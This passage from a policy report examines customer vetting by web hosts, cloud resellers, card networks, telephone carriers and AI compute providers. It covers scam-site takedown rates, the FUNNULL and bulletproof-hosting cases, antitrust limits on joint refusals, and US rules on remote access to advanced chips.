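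However, some owners removed abuse out of principle, and one said he did not want his machines to attack other people's. Firms that served large businesses or public bodies also gave much more attention to security. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, since the interviewees volunteered and a host that profits from crime has little reason to talk to researchers.

An October 2026 test in *ReDence* measured what happens after a scam website is reported. The researchers built an AI system that investigates websites for signs of fraud and ran it for four weeks on newly registered web addresses. It examined about 553,000 working sites and flagged 4,054, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 4,042 of these were scams. They immediately reported each scam to the companies that provided its hosting or domain name, and to the makers of browser warnings.

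About 18 per cent of the sites were unavailable at the first check, and 41 per cent within seven days of the report. Of the 71 providers, 27 never replied and 18 only acknowledged the message. The other 26 confirmed that the reports had helped them to take down 583 sites, about three-fifths of the roughly 950 that disappeared during the week. The rest may have disappeared for other reasons, since some scammers close their own sites. The study had no comparison group of unreported sites. It also uses "hosting provider" and "registrar" loosely, so it does not show which kind of company was slow.

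The results varied greatly with the kind of scam.

| Type of scam | Unavailable at first check | Unavailable within seven days | Median hours until unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a bank or card company | 46% | 81% | 40 |
| Fake technical support | 33% | 67% | 54 |
| Imitating a government agency | 22% | 49% | 61 |
| Fake online purchases | 11% | 31% | 138 |
| Fake home improvement | 6% | 22% | 154 |

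A fake bank page may be easier to recognise than a fake roofing company. Banks can also pay specialist firms to find and report imitations, and some of the hosts whom Stivala and colleagues interviewed dealt promptly with reports from such firms. The software company that pursued counterfeiters from bank to bank put similar pressure on card acquirers, but nobody does this for people who have lost money to a fake roofer.

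Premise 3, that lax vetting is hard to see, is becoming less true here. The detection system ran on two workstations, and when the researchers checked 2,000 of the sites it had passed as harmless, they found one scam. Hosts told them that the evidence in the reports made cases quicker to verify. Outsiders can now find scams with little hardware and send hosts the proof, yet 27 companies did not answer. If researchers published each host's name beside its response, customers and other networks could see which ones ignore complaints.

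Some abuse stays online for months. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) spent 13 months tracking PDF files that lure readers into clicking harmful links. Files on object storage, a cloud service for keeping large numbers of files, stayed online for six months on average, longer than on any other kind of hosting. Criminals kept adding files to 1,818 web domains throughout the period.

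Abuse is also spread across many providers. An analysis published by the Internet Society found that no cloud provider dominated the hosting of malicious domains, and that providers with a large market share did not necessarily host a large share of the abuse. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world cloud market in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. Even if all three vetted perfectly, a refused customer could try many other hosts. Enforcers can focus on the few registrars that sell most blocklisted domain names, but no similarly small group of cloud providers accounts for most of the abuse.

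### A reseller between the cloud and the scammer

Resale makes vetting even harder. M3AAWG warns that resellers can sell to other resellers, and that each extra layer may delay the response to a complaint. FUNNULL, the company that spread its domain names among registrars, exploited this weakness to rent addresses from the largest clouds.

According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, FUNNULL, based in the Philippines, bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies around the world and sold them to criminals. It also supplied website templates and generated large numbers of similar domain names, so scammers could quickly move to another name and address when a site went down. Hundreds of thousands of the sites it served were used for "pig butchering", in which a stranger befriends the victim online and talks them into investing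 on a fake trading site.

Suppose a man in Ohio opens one of these sites. His browser looks up the site's name and follows a chain of automatically generated names to an address belonging to an American cloud company. The machine there forwards his request to the scam site. His security software detects an ordinary American address. The cloud company has no direct dealings with the scammer, and its customer seems to run a content delivery network, a lawful business that forwards traffic for other websites.

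The Treasury linked FUNNULL to most of the virtual currency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. American victims reported more than $200 million in losses, averaging over $150,000 each, which implies roughly 1,300 people. Many victims never report, so the true total is probably higher.

The security company Silent Push exposed FUNNULL's network in October 2024. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that in January 2025 Silent Push found dozens of the same Amazon and Microsoft addresses still forwarding FUNNULL's traffic. Silent Push's *Infrastructure Laundering* acknowledges that the cloud providers kept banning addresses, but argues that they acted too slowly. Amazon and Microsoft both promised to remove FUNNULL.

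A Silent Push researcher told KrebsOnSecurity that by late May, Microsoft's addresses had disappeared from FUNNULL's network, while Amazon's remained, including one that seemed to date from 2023. Amazon replied that it had stopped hundreds of attempts by the group that year. Both statements can be true, since a company can block hundreds of new attempts and still overlook an old server. Silent Push sells this kind of intelligence and benefits from the publicity, but the FBI published its own technical account of FUNNULL's use of American cloud addresses.

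The two clouds had the same public evidence but, according to Silent Push, acted on it at different speeds. A card network could have charged the slower company for the delay. For the clouds, the closest thing to a penalty was bad publicity until the Treasury sanctioned FUNNULL and its administrator on 29 May 2025.

Sanctions generally prohibit American companies from doing business with the people and firms named, and the Treasury can fine a company that does so even if it did not know who its customer was. But a cloud company can match a customer against the sanctions list only if the customer gives its real name. Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* warned after the sanctions were announced that Western companies might still have accounts belonging to the sanctioned administrator.

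Nearly a year later, the criminal network that had relied on FUNNULL was still operating. Security Boulevard's *Major Scam Network Triad Nexus Adapts Operations to Avoid U.S. Scrutiny* (2026) reports Silent Push's finding that the network had turned to front companies and major legitimate clouds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Triad Nexus Expands Global Fraud Operations Despite US Sanctions* reports that it had also begun to block visitors from the United States and pursue victims in emerging markets. If so, American sanctions may have protected some Americans by moving the harm to other countries, much as the Chinese registry's identity checks protected .cn while the spammers went elsewhere. The clouds' sign-up checks evidently did not keep the network out, even after its methods were public.

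### Hosts that sell indifference

Some hosts advertise that they don't vet. "Bulletproof" hosts rent servers to criminals and promise to ignore complaints and police requests. One of them, Virtualine, offered hosting for "all illegal/black hat activities", according to *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026). In January 2026, authorities in three countries complained to Virtualine about a forum that sold sexual images of children, and prosecutors allege that it kept serving the customer.

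Bulletproof hosts once kept physical servers in countries with weak laws. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) explains that criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers that blend into legitimate networks. Bulletproof hosts increasingly resell capacity from legitimate companies, so careless sign-up checks at an ordinary cloud help keep them in business. If other networks block one of these hosts, it can get a new network number from an internet registry within two to five business days and move its addresses there.

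Governments have pursued such hosts repeatedly since 2025. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries that May, and the United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July. In November the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, which had served several ransomware gangs. In July 2026 American prosecutors unsealed charges against three Russians and their hosting services over attacks that, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*, caused more than $62 million in losses. In October the FBI seized Virtualine's web domain.

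Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* describes Media Land's network as still active after the sanctions. The hosting service of its operator, known online as yalishanda, collapsed in late April 2026, five months after the sanctions. A Russian court record from the same period concerns his appeal against house arrest in a fraud case. The timing suggests that his trouble with the Russian authorities did more damage than the sanctions.

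Regular customers then abandoned yalishanda, and Intel 471 found newer hosts competing in a more fragmented market. This is displacement, but nobody has counted how many customers found a new host or what they paid. Virtualine may allow a better measurement. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine received almost a fifth of the illicit money that TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, saw reaching bulletproof hosts in 2026. TRM warns that seizing a domain does not prove that the operator has stopped work. But cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so researchers could follow Virtualine's customers and see whom they pay next. This is a more direct way to track refused customers than any of the other industries offers.

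The November 2025 government guide addresses the networks that carry these hosts' traffic. It advises internet providers to list malicious addresses and block them for a set period, such as 90 days, then ask the responsible network to confirm that it has removed the abusers. If it has not, the block resumes. Providers would also write a common code of conduct into their contracts for exchanging traffic. This would create a duty to refuse without a regulator, but it depends on providers voluntarily giving up traffic and answering complaints from customers whose lawful connections fail.

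The agencies hope that blocking might drive criminals from lax hosts to legitimate ones that respond to complaints and police requests. How much this displacement would help depends on how reliably those hosts respond, and 27 of the 71 providers in the October test did not answer.

### What a good name is worth

Other networks may refuse traffic from a host that tolerates abuse, though no rule requires them to. This penalizes the host, because its honest customers' emails bounce and its support desk fills with complaints. M3AAWG's chairman presented the 2015 recommendations as a way to reduce these problems, according to CircleID (2015).

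Blocking by other networks weighs most heavily on small legitimate hosts. If a small host puts 200 websites on one address and one of them sends spam, a block on that address also cuts off 199 innocent customers, some of whom will leave. Other networks are much more cautious about blocking the largest American clouds, because a broad block would cut their own users off from many legitimate sites. That caution is one reason FUNNULL wanted Amazon and Microsoft addresses. M3AAWG recommends giving every customer a separate address where IPv6, the newer addressing system, makes this possible, so that victims can block one abuser without blocking the neighbours. But this also means the host loses less business by keeping an abuser.

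Large clouds have other reasons to care about their reputations. Journalists and sanctions officials notice them, and they sell to banks and governments that ask about security. Amazon and Microsoft both made public promises about FUNNULL within months of its exposure, which an obscure host might not have done. But business customers mainly want their own data to be safe, and they have little reason to leave over a scam site on another Amazon server that does them no harm. Reputation therefore gives a large cloud a stronger motive to protect its customers than to protect the people some of those customers defraud.

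Bulletproof hosts earn a good reputation through the opposite conduct. Criminals choose hosts with a record of staying online, and they punish bad service. Exploit, a cybercriminal forum, banned the host yalishanda after a customer complained that yalishanda's hosting had been down for several days.

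## Antitrust limits and the wrongful refusal of lawful customers

A vetting scheme can also fail by refusing people it ought to accept, and this does more harm when they cannot buy elsewhere. Suppose that all twelve sellers of bulk text messages in the earlier example refuse any customer without a public business address, and that nobody else sells the service. The scheme holds up in all three senses, because the rule stays in force, every member follows it and refused customers have nowhere else to go. But a women's refuge that keeps its address secret can no longer text appointment reminders. If one of the twelve had been lax, the refuge could have bought from that seller, though a fraudster would have done the same.

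Members of a vetting scheme may also use it against their rivals. When banks jointly owned Visa and Mastercard, both networks barred member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that these rules broke antitrust law. The rules had nothing to do with crime, but a rule against careless sellers could exclude a competitor in the same way.

### When refusing honest customers pays

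Competition can make a seller too strict as well as too lax. In the earlier arithmetic, a firm refuses a doubtful customer when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size exceeds the profit. The chance of a penalty depends on how many such customers are criminals. If c is the share of criminals in a group, t the chance that the enforcer traces a criminal back to the seller, F the fine and G the profit on one customer, the firm does best to refuse the whole group when

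c > G / (t × F).

Suppose a telephone company earns $20 in profit from each customer in a group, and the enforcer traces one criminal in ten. At $2,500 per call, the rate in the Telnyx notice, a criminal who places 1,000 calls could cost the company $2.5 million, or an average of $250,000 after allowing for the criminals who are never traced. The company would then do better to refuse the whole group if more than one customer in 12,500 is a criminal. If it earned $100 per customer, the threshold would be one in 2,500. Price competition that cuts profit from $100 to $20 per customer therefore lowers the threshold for refusal to one-fifth of its previous level, provided the company has enough money to pay the full fine.

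The company loses $20 on each honest customer it turns away, and the customer bears the rest of the harm. A closer check would separate some honest people from the criminals, but it isn't worth making for the company if it costs more than $20. People who lack ordinary documents are the most likely to be turned away. In July 2026, the civil-society letter *FNPRM on Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026) urged the FCC not to make telephone companies collect identity documents from every subscriber. INCOMPAS (2026), which represents competitive telephone companies, would accept a validated address and a verified email address or second telephone number, with further checks for customers who pose more risk or call in volume. Companies would then refuse fewer ordinary subscribers for lack of documents.

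### When a joint refusal is an illegal boycott

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a court that hears a complaint about a refusal to deal first asks whether there was an agreement. A telephone company that drops a supplier on its own judgement has usually broken no antitrust law, although a monopolist has less freedom. If several companies agreed to drop the supplier, the court may condemn the boycott outright, without studying its effects, or judge it by the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against legitimate benefits.

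Under antitrust law, fighting wrongdoing does not excuse a boycott. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress designers had its members refuse to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. It ran its own tribunals and circulated the names of uncooperative shops. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the scheme was illegal, that it would be illegal even if copying were unlawful, and that private firms could not act as a government for their trade.

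In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange told its members to disconnect their private telephone wires to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who relied on the wires but did not belong to the exchange. It refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that such a collective refusal would ordinarily be illegal in itself. Securities law required the exchange to regulate its members, which could excuse some exclusions, but only as far as necessary to make that law work. Nothing in the law justified denying Silver notice, reasons and a chance to reply. Without them, the Court reasoned, an exchange could hide an anticompetitive motive and courts could not review its decision.

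In 1978 the members of a cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest, which bought goods wholesale, expelled Pacific Stationery without notice, explanation or a hearing. A federal appeals court held that the lack of a hearing made the expulsion illegal, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). The Court said that Silver's right to a hearing came from the exchange's special position under securities law, and that a missing hearing does not by itself make an expulsion illegal. Courts should condemn an expulsion outright only if the group has market power or controls something that firms need to compete. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the members' price, though it lost the share of profits that members received.

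The *Northwest* test is a problem for industry vetting consortia because expulsion matters most where membership is essential. If the FCC bans unsigned internet calls, as it proposes, the call-signing token will become essential, and revocation by a board of competitors will be much closer to the kind of exclusion that courts condemn. STI-GA, the signing authority, cites *Northwest* when it argues that competitors must be especially careful about keeping a provider out of the market. A losing defendant in a private antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused, and the defendants here could include the board members' employers.

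Government involvement can protect a scheme from antitrust claims. STI-GA lists three possible defences: that a company was only petitioning the government, that a regulator's close supervision rules out applying antitrust law, or that a company was complying in good faith with a regulator's rules. It doubts that these, or a promise of protection from the FCC, would cover its board completely. The surest protection is for the government to decide which companies to exclude. When the FCC removes a company from its register, the law requires other companies to refuse its calls, so the refusal doesn't depend on a vote by competitors.

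### Sharing facts and leaving each firm to decide

Competitors have much more freedom to exchange information about customers who cheat them. In the 1920s, cement makers sold contractors the cement for a particular building at a fixed price. Some contractors signed such contracts with several makers for the same building and, if the market price rose, took all the cement. The makers' trade association collected details of these contracts and circulated them, along with reports of customers who paid late. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed this because the information helped sellers prevent fraud and each seller remained free to act on it or not.

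US antitrust agencies now offer less guidance on information exchanges between competitors than they used to. In 2023 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew health-care policy statements that had described some exchanges as safe and that many other industries had relied on. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Neither withdrawal covered their joint 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the closest of these documents to customer vetting. Under that statement, properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information differs from prices, output and business plans. A list of addresses that send malicious traffic easily fits that description, but a file on which business customers a rival serves, and why it dropped one, could reveal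 something about the rival's business.

The telephone industry has begun to share facts in this way. In a joint September filing, 49 State Attorneys General (2026) described Insights, a new tool from the Industry Traceback Group that gives a carrier a supplier's history of traced calls and a proprietary risk score. A supplier can check and dispute a count of traced calls, but a score is harder to dispute without knowing how the group calculates it. Published criteria therefore matter even when carriers don't vote on whom to refuse.

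Sharing facts about a company can also exclude it almost as completely as a vote to refuse it. Under the FCC's proposals, a carrier would consider whether other carriers had already refused a supplier. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five carriers would wrongly refuse an honest company one time in ten. If they judge independently, the chance that all five refuse it is one in 100,000. But if the first refusal makes each of the others refuse four times in five, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4 per cent. The carriers have not agreed to anything, so antitrust law would probably not help the company. It would need the first refusal corrected and the other four carriers told of the correction, which a register of refusals could do only if it had an appeal procedure.

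### A merchant on the terminated list

Mastercard's list of terminated merchants resembles the cement makers' exchange. Acquirers report facts, and each decides for itself whether to accept a listed merchant. That probably keeps the list legal under antitrust law, but it does little to help a merchant listed by mistake.

A small business can meet a ground for listing without doing anything wrong. Suppose a shop makes 400 sales of garden furniture in the relevant period, and seven buyers dispute their payments after a supplier delivers late. The disputes amount to 1.75 per cent of sales and, at $800 each, total $5,600. Both figures exceed Mastercard's limits of 1.5 per cent and $5,000. If the acquirer closes the account, it must list the shop for five years.

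Mastercard does not verify what acquirers report, and it warns in its rules that entries may be wrong. In general, it removes an entry early only if the acquirer that made it reports an error, or if the merchant was listed for poor data security and the acquirer confirms that the merchant has since met the standard. The merchant must therefore appeal to the acquirer that dropped it. It can sue the acquirer, but a lawsuit may last longer than a small shop can survive without card payments.

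A rival can bring a case against an acquirer for leaving a dishonest merchant off the shared list, but no other acquirer complains if it lists an honest one. Letting rivals bring these cases makes reporting reliable, but it also encourages mistaken reports, because an acquirer may report a merchant it thinks is probably innocent just to be safe.

Antitrust law is a poor remedy for a wrongly refused furniture shop because it protects competition rather than individual competitors, and buyers would still have plenty of other shops. A right of appeal would have to come from Mastercard or a regulator. Mastercard could, for example, require the acquirer to show its evidence to an independent reviewer and charge the acquirer for entries that the reviewer overturns.

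### Lawful adult games on Steam and itch.io

In 2025 a dispute over video games showed how a network's penalty can lead businesses to refuse lawful sales even when no one orders them to. That July, Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving websites that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, then banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed a number of games. About a week later itch.io, a smaller site popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games, including many unrelated to the campaign, from search while it reviewed them.

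In a statement on 1 August, Mastercard denied responsibility, saying it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction on game sites. It said it allows all lawful purchases but requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones, including illegal adult content. Valve, which owns Steam, told reporters that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly. Valve said its payment processors had rejected its policy of selling any legal game, citing Mastercard's rule against sales that may damage the Mastercard brand.

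Both accounts can be true. Under the programme described earlier, an acquirer may owe $200,000 for a merchant whose sales are illegal or brand-damaging. An acquirer that keeps 0.5 per cent of a $10 game earns five cents, so it would need 4 million such sales to earn back one full charge. Because the rule is vague and the penalty heavy, it is prudent for the acquirer to refuse any game that might break the rule, without Mastercard having to object to a particular game or decide exactly what the rule forbids. An antitrust claim would also be difficult, because each instruction seems to have passed down a chain of contracts, with no sign of an agreement among rival acquirers.

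The US government was meanwhile trying to discourage such refusals by banks. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an order on fair banking that condemned financial companies for restricting customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the companies disfavour "for political reasons". In October two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed to stop their examiners from pressing banks to drop customers who might harm a bank's reputation. In December the Comptroller's office reported preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to several lawful industries, including adult entertainment.

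It is unclear whether these measures would have saved the games. An acquirer that drops a merchant because it fears a $200,000 charge has a commercial reason, and the October proposal concerned bank examiners, so it would not have changed the card network's brand rule. A direct penalty for wrongful refusal would do more. If each refusal in the telephone example cost the company an average of $230 in such penalties, it would refuse the group only when more than one customer in 1,000 was a criminal, instead of one in 12,500. But the regulator would have to tell wrongful refusals from justified ones, or the penalty would encourage companies to keep criminals as customers.

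### Telnyx and the traceback group

Telnyx's competitors take part in the Industry Traceback Group, which "immediately" suspended the company when the FCC proposed fining it, according to the brief Telnyx filed at the Supreme Court a year later. Another trade association, i3Forum, suspended Telnyx while reviewing the FCC's allegations. Telnyx reports that it lost many customers and substantial revenue after the FCC's notice, though it would be hard to separate the effect of the suspensions from that of the FCC's own publicity.

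The group is the FCC's official traceback consortium, not an ordinary trade club, and while it was outside the group, Telnyx had no part in the industry's main discussions of robocall policy. However, Telnyx kept selling telephone service throughout. Under *Northwest*, a court would ask whether Telnyx needed membership to compete, and its continued business suggests that it did not. The brief challenges the FCC's power to impose fines and does not ask the Court to rule on the suspension.

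The group let Telnyx back in after about a year. Telnyx says the FCC supported its return after reading the company's answer to the notice. If so, the FCC helped end an exclusion that its own allegation had led to, without ever ruling on whether the allegation was true. It has no deadline for ruling. A company with fewer lawyers might have waited longer for the FCC's support.

Congress addressed part of this problem by barring the FCC from using a proposed fine against a company in its other proceedings until the company has paid or a court has finally ordered it to pay. That rule does not bind trade groups or other telephone companies. The FCC's May 2026 plan for upstream vetting would require every carrier to check whether a supplier had been the subject of an enforcement action, including a proposed fine. Carriers could then hold against Telnyx an allegation that the FCC itself may not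 use in another proceeding.

### Whether carriers would use vetting against their rivals

The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which contains that plan, asks how likely it is that companies would abuse upstream vetting "for anticompetitive purposes". Abuse is possible because telephone companies buy from one another while competing for the same customers. A large carrier might reject a smaller rival's paperwork because the rival has begun to win its customers.

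The FCC's main safeguard is a standard of objective reasonableness. A carrier would have to refuse a supplier when the evidence gave it a reasonable basis to expect illegal calls, and could also be at fault for refusing without one. A carrier that decided reasonably would be safe from liability under communications law, but this protection does not on its face extend to antitrust claims. The FCC also asks whether to penalise carriers that abuse the power to refuse.

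The attorneys general supported the standard and a limited safe harbour. They also want a carrier's failure to follow the vetting rules to count as evidence that it knew, or should have known, about its supplier's illegal calls. The American Bankers Association (2026), with twelve other finance groups, strongly supported a duty to cut off suppliers when evidence shows that they are enabling illegal calls. These groups see the harm from lax vetting directly because criminals impersonate their members. Their proposals would make it riskier for a carrier to keep a doubtful supplier, which by the earlier arithmetic would lead to more mistaken refusals.

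The Voice on the Net Coalition (2026) represents internet telephone companies, which would often be the ones examined. It called letting large companies decide who may send calls "inherently anti-competitive", and thought the FCC's standard too weak because a blocked company could go out of business before it won a remedy. It pointed out that software already blocks or mislabels lawful calls, with little recourse for the caller. By its count, 45 companies, or 0.4 per cent of those on the register, carry 90 per cent of the illegal calls, and the FCC could investigate them itself. FCC investigations would avoid the antitrust problem, but the agency's record on removals suggests they would be slow.

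The coalition's strongest argument is about timing. A supplier would have only its five business days' notice, and the FCC expects the two companies to settle any dispute between themselves. But a company that loses its call-signing token can appeal to the FCC after going through STI-GA's process, and the FCC has given itself 180 days to decide these appeals. Few small telephone companies could last that long without a route for their calls. An appeal would protect them only if someone independent could order the carrier to keep taking lawful calls in the meantime, which would also give a fraudulent company more time.

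The FCC does propose that a carrier give the refused company its findings and reasons in writing. The stock exchange never gave Silver such an explanation, and having one would help a company prove in court that a rival had acted in bad faith. Before going to court, however, the company could take its objections only to the carrier that refused it.

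## Screening the customers of computing providers

Compute providers run data centres full of specialised chips, which they rent by the hour to developers who train and run AI models. Telephone companies already have a duty to screen their customers and are arguing over its details, but compute providers have had almost no such duty. A binding American limit on whom their data centres abroad may serve took effect only on 19 November 2026. Supporters of screening want to stop foreign armed forces from renting chips that US law keeps them from buying, and they want governments to know who is building the most powerful models.

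### Three designs

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that American providers vet any customer who uses an exceptional amount of computing. They would measure it by the total number of arithmetic operations that the customer's chips perform, which a provider can estimate from its bills:

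total operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per chip per second

The threshold would start at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. If that is 2 × 10²⁵ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ a second, a customer renting 10,000 chips would reach the threshold after 23 days, while one renting 100 would need more than six years. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which the larger customer would trigger after about 12 and 19 days. If that customer had not passed the check by day 23, the provider would cut it off.

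The check would resemble the one a bank runs on its customers. The customer would supply proof of incorporation and name its directors, anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it, and anyone to whom it sublets the chips. It would also say what it would use the chips for. The provider would verify the answers against government registers and report to the Commerce Department only customers who match an official high-risk profile, for example because they appear on an American blacklist, conceal the source of their money, or want far more computing than the leading models use. The department could then order the provider to pause or end the service. Egan and Heim prefer supervised rental to a ban partly because a government cannot recall a chip that has left the country.

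The threshold deliberately leaves out some dangers. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some smaller models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and a customer could train one without approaching the threshold.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed four roles for computing providers in *Governing Through the Cloud*. A provider would protect models from theft, keep records of how much computing each customer uses, verify who its customers are and what kind of work they run, and in some cases refuse service to those who break the rules. A provider can probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell a large training run from everyday use of a finished model. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not tell what the model was trained on or whether the developer had tested it for safety.

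This design would extend record-keeping to American customers above the threshold and to developers that use their own data centres. Governments now depend largely on what AI companies report about themselves, and these records could give them another source of information. But some of the largest cloud companies would be checking businesses in which they have a stake, since Microsoft is a partner of the AI developer OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are partners of its rival Anthropic.

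The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, published the third design on 29 January 2024. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces it to two presidential orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and a later one on AI. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify their foreign customers, however little computing those customers used. BIS also proposed powers to restrict foreign cyber attackers' access.

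According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a separate duty would have required providers to report any transaction they knew could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by choosing not to learn the facts.

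The main objections to such schemes concern lost business, privacy and cost. Egan and Heim concede that if the United States acts alone, customers who value privacy may move to countries with lighter rules. They also expect strong resistance to any requirement that intrudes on customers' work. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing a customer's data. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. A high threshold would spare most cloud customers such checks, but the identity checks in the Commerce proposal had no threshold and would have burdened small sales the most. Not all of the industry is hostile. Microsoft called for know-your-customer checks on advanced AI in 2023, though it can absorb the cost more easily than a small competitor.

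### The law in December 2026

The Commerce proposal appears to have stalled. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order on AI, which undercut the duty to report model training but left in place the 2021 order on which the identity checks are based. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted. Since then the government has relied mainly on its controls on the chips.

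Those controls had a long-standing gap for cloud computing. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's offices anywhere in the world, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips and rent them to the same company.

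The Biden administration tried to restrict such rentals in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which stayed in the regulations for another 18 months but left no compliance to measure. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the department dropped a draft of another worldwide rule in March 2026. On 31 May, according to Greenberg Traurig, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied. It added that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they already had (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026).

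Meanwhile BIS had begun to consider some chip sales to China case by case. A rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese buyer therefore has to vet its own users on behalf of the US government. American officials would find it hard to send test customers to a data centre in China, so their main leverage is the power to refuse the buyer's next shipment.

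The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows the 2009 exception. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts such a service. Sellers and data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

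Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. At full speed, that many chips perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ in a year. Outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Real training runs well below full speed, so a run that size on these chips would take considerably longer than a year. The rule limits how much computing a customer can use at once, whereas Egan and Heim would limit the total, so a patient customer could stay below the American limit indefinitely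 while its total grew.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in online shops, are exempt. This exemption may be hard to police because, although a provider can measure how much computing a customer uses, by the reasoning of Heim and colleagues it may need to see the customer's code to know whether the customer is training a recommender.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. Chips inside the United States seem to fall outside the new control, because nobody exports them. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (June 2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a bill that would deal partly with rentals from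 American cloud companies. Under the bill, providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. That would help providers that want to report a customer, but careless ones could remain silent.

Other governments have focused on developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Act does not require the company renting out the chips to identify the developer. Egan and Heim expected the British government to be wary of customer checks because its 2023 policy paper warned against unnecessary burdens on users of AI.

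| Scheme | Who checks | What triggers the check | What goes to the government | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | American compute provider | Total computing near a high threshold | Customers who match a high-risk profile | Proposal |
| Heim and colleagues | Compute provider, including a developer's own data centre | Computing on the scale of the most advanced models | Records of use and rule violations, as the law requires | Proposal |
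| Commerce Department, 2024 | American cloud company and its foreign resellers | Any foreign customer | Training of large models with potential uses in cyberattacks | Apparently stalled |
| Chip licences for China, January 2026 | Recipient of the chips | Remote access to the chips | The exporter's licence application | In force |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chip seller and data centre abroad | More than 12 million TPP for companies from listed countries | Licence application | In force |
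| Cloud Security Act | Cloud company | Its own suspicion | Voluntary reports | Bill |

### Who rents out chips

Amazon, Microsoft and Google held two-thirds of the world cloud market in 2024, but that figure covers all cloud services, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Egan and Heim named those three, Nvidia and Oracle as the companies with the most advanced computing in 2023. Specialist firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda rent out AI chips as their main business. On marketplaces such as Vast.ai, owners of spare chips rent them to strangers, sometimes a single chip for an hour. Resellers stand between cloud companies and users, and can hide who the real users are, as FUNNULL did.

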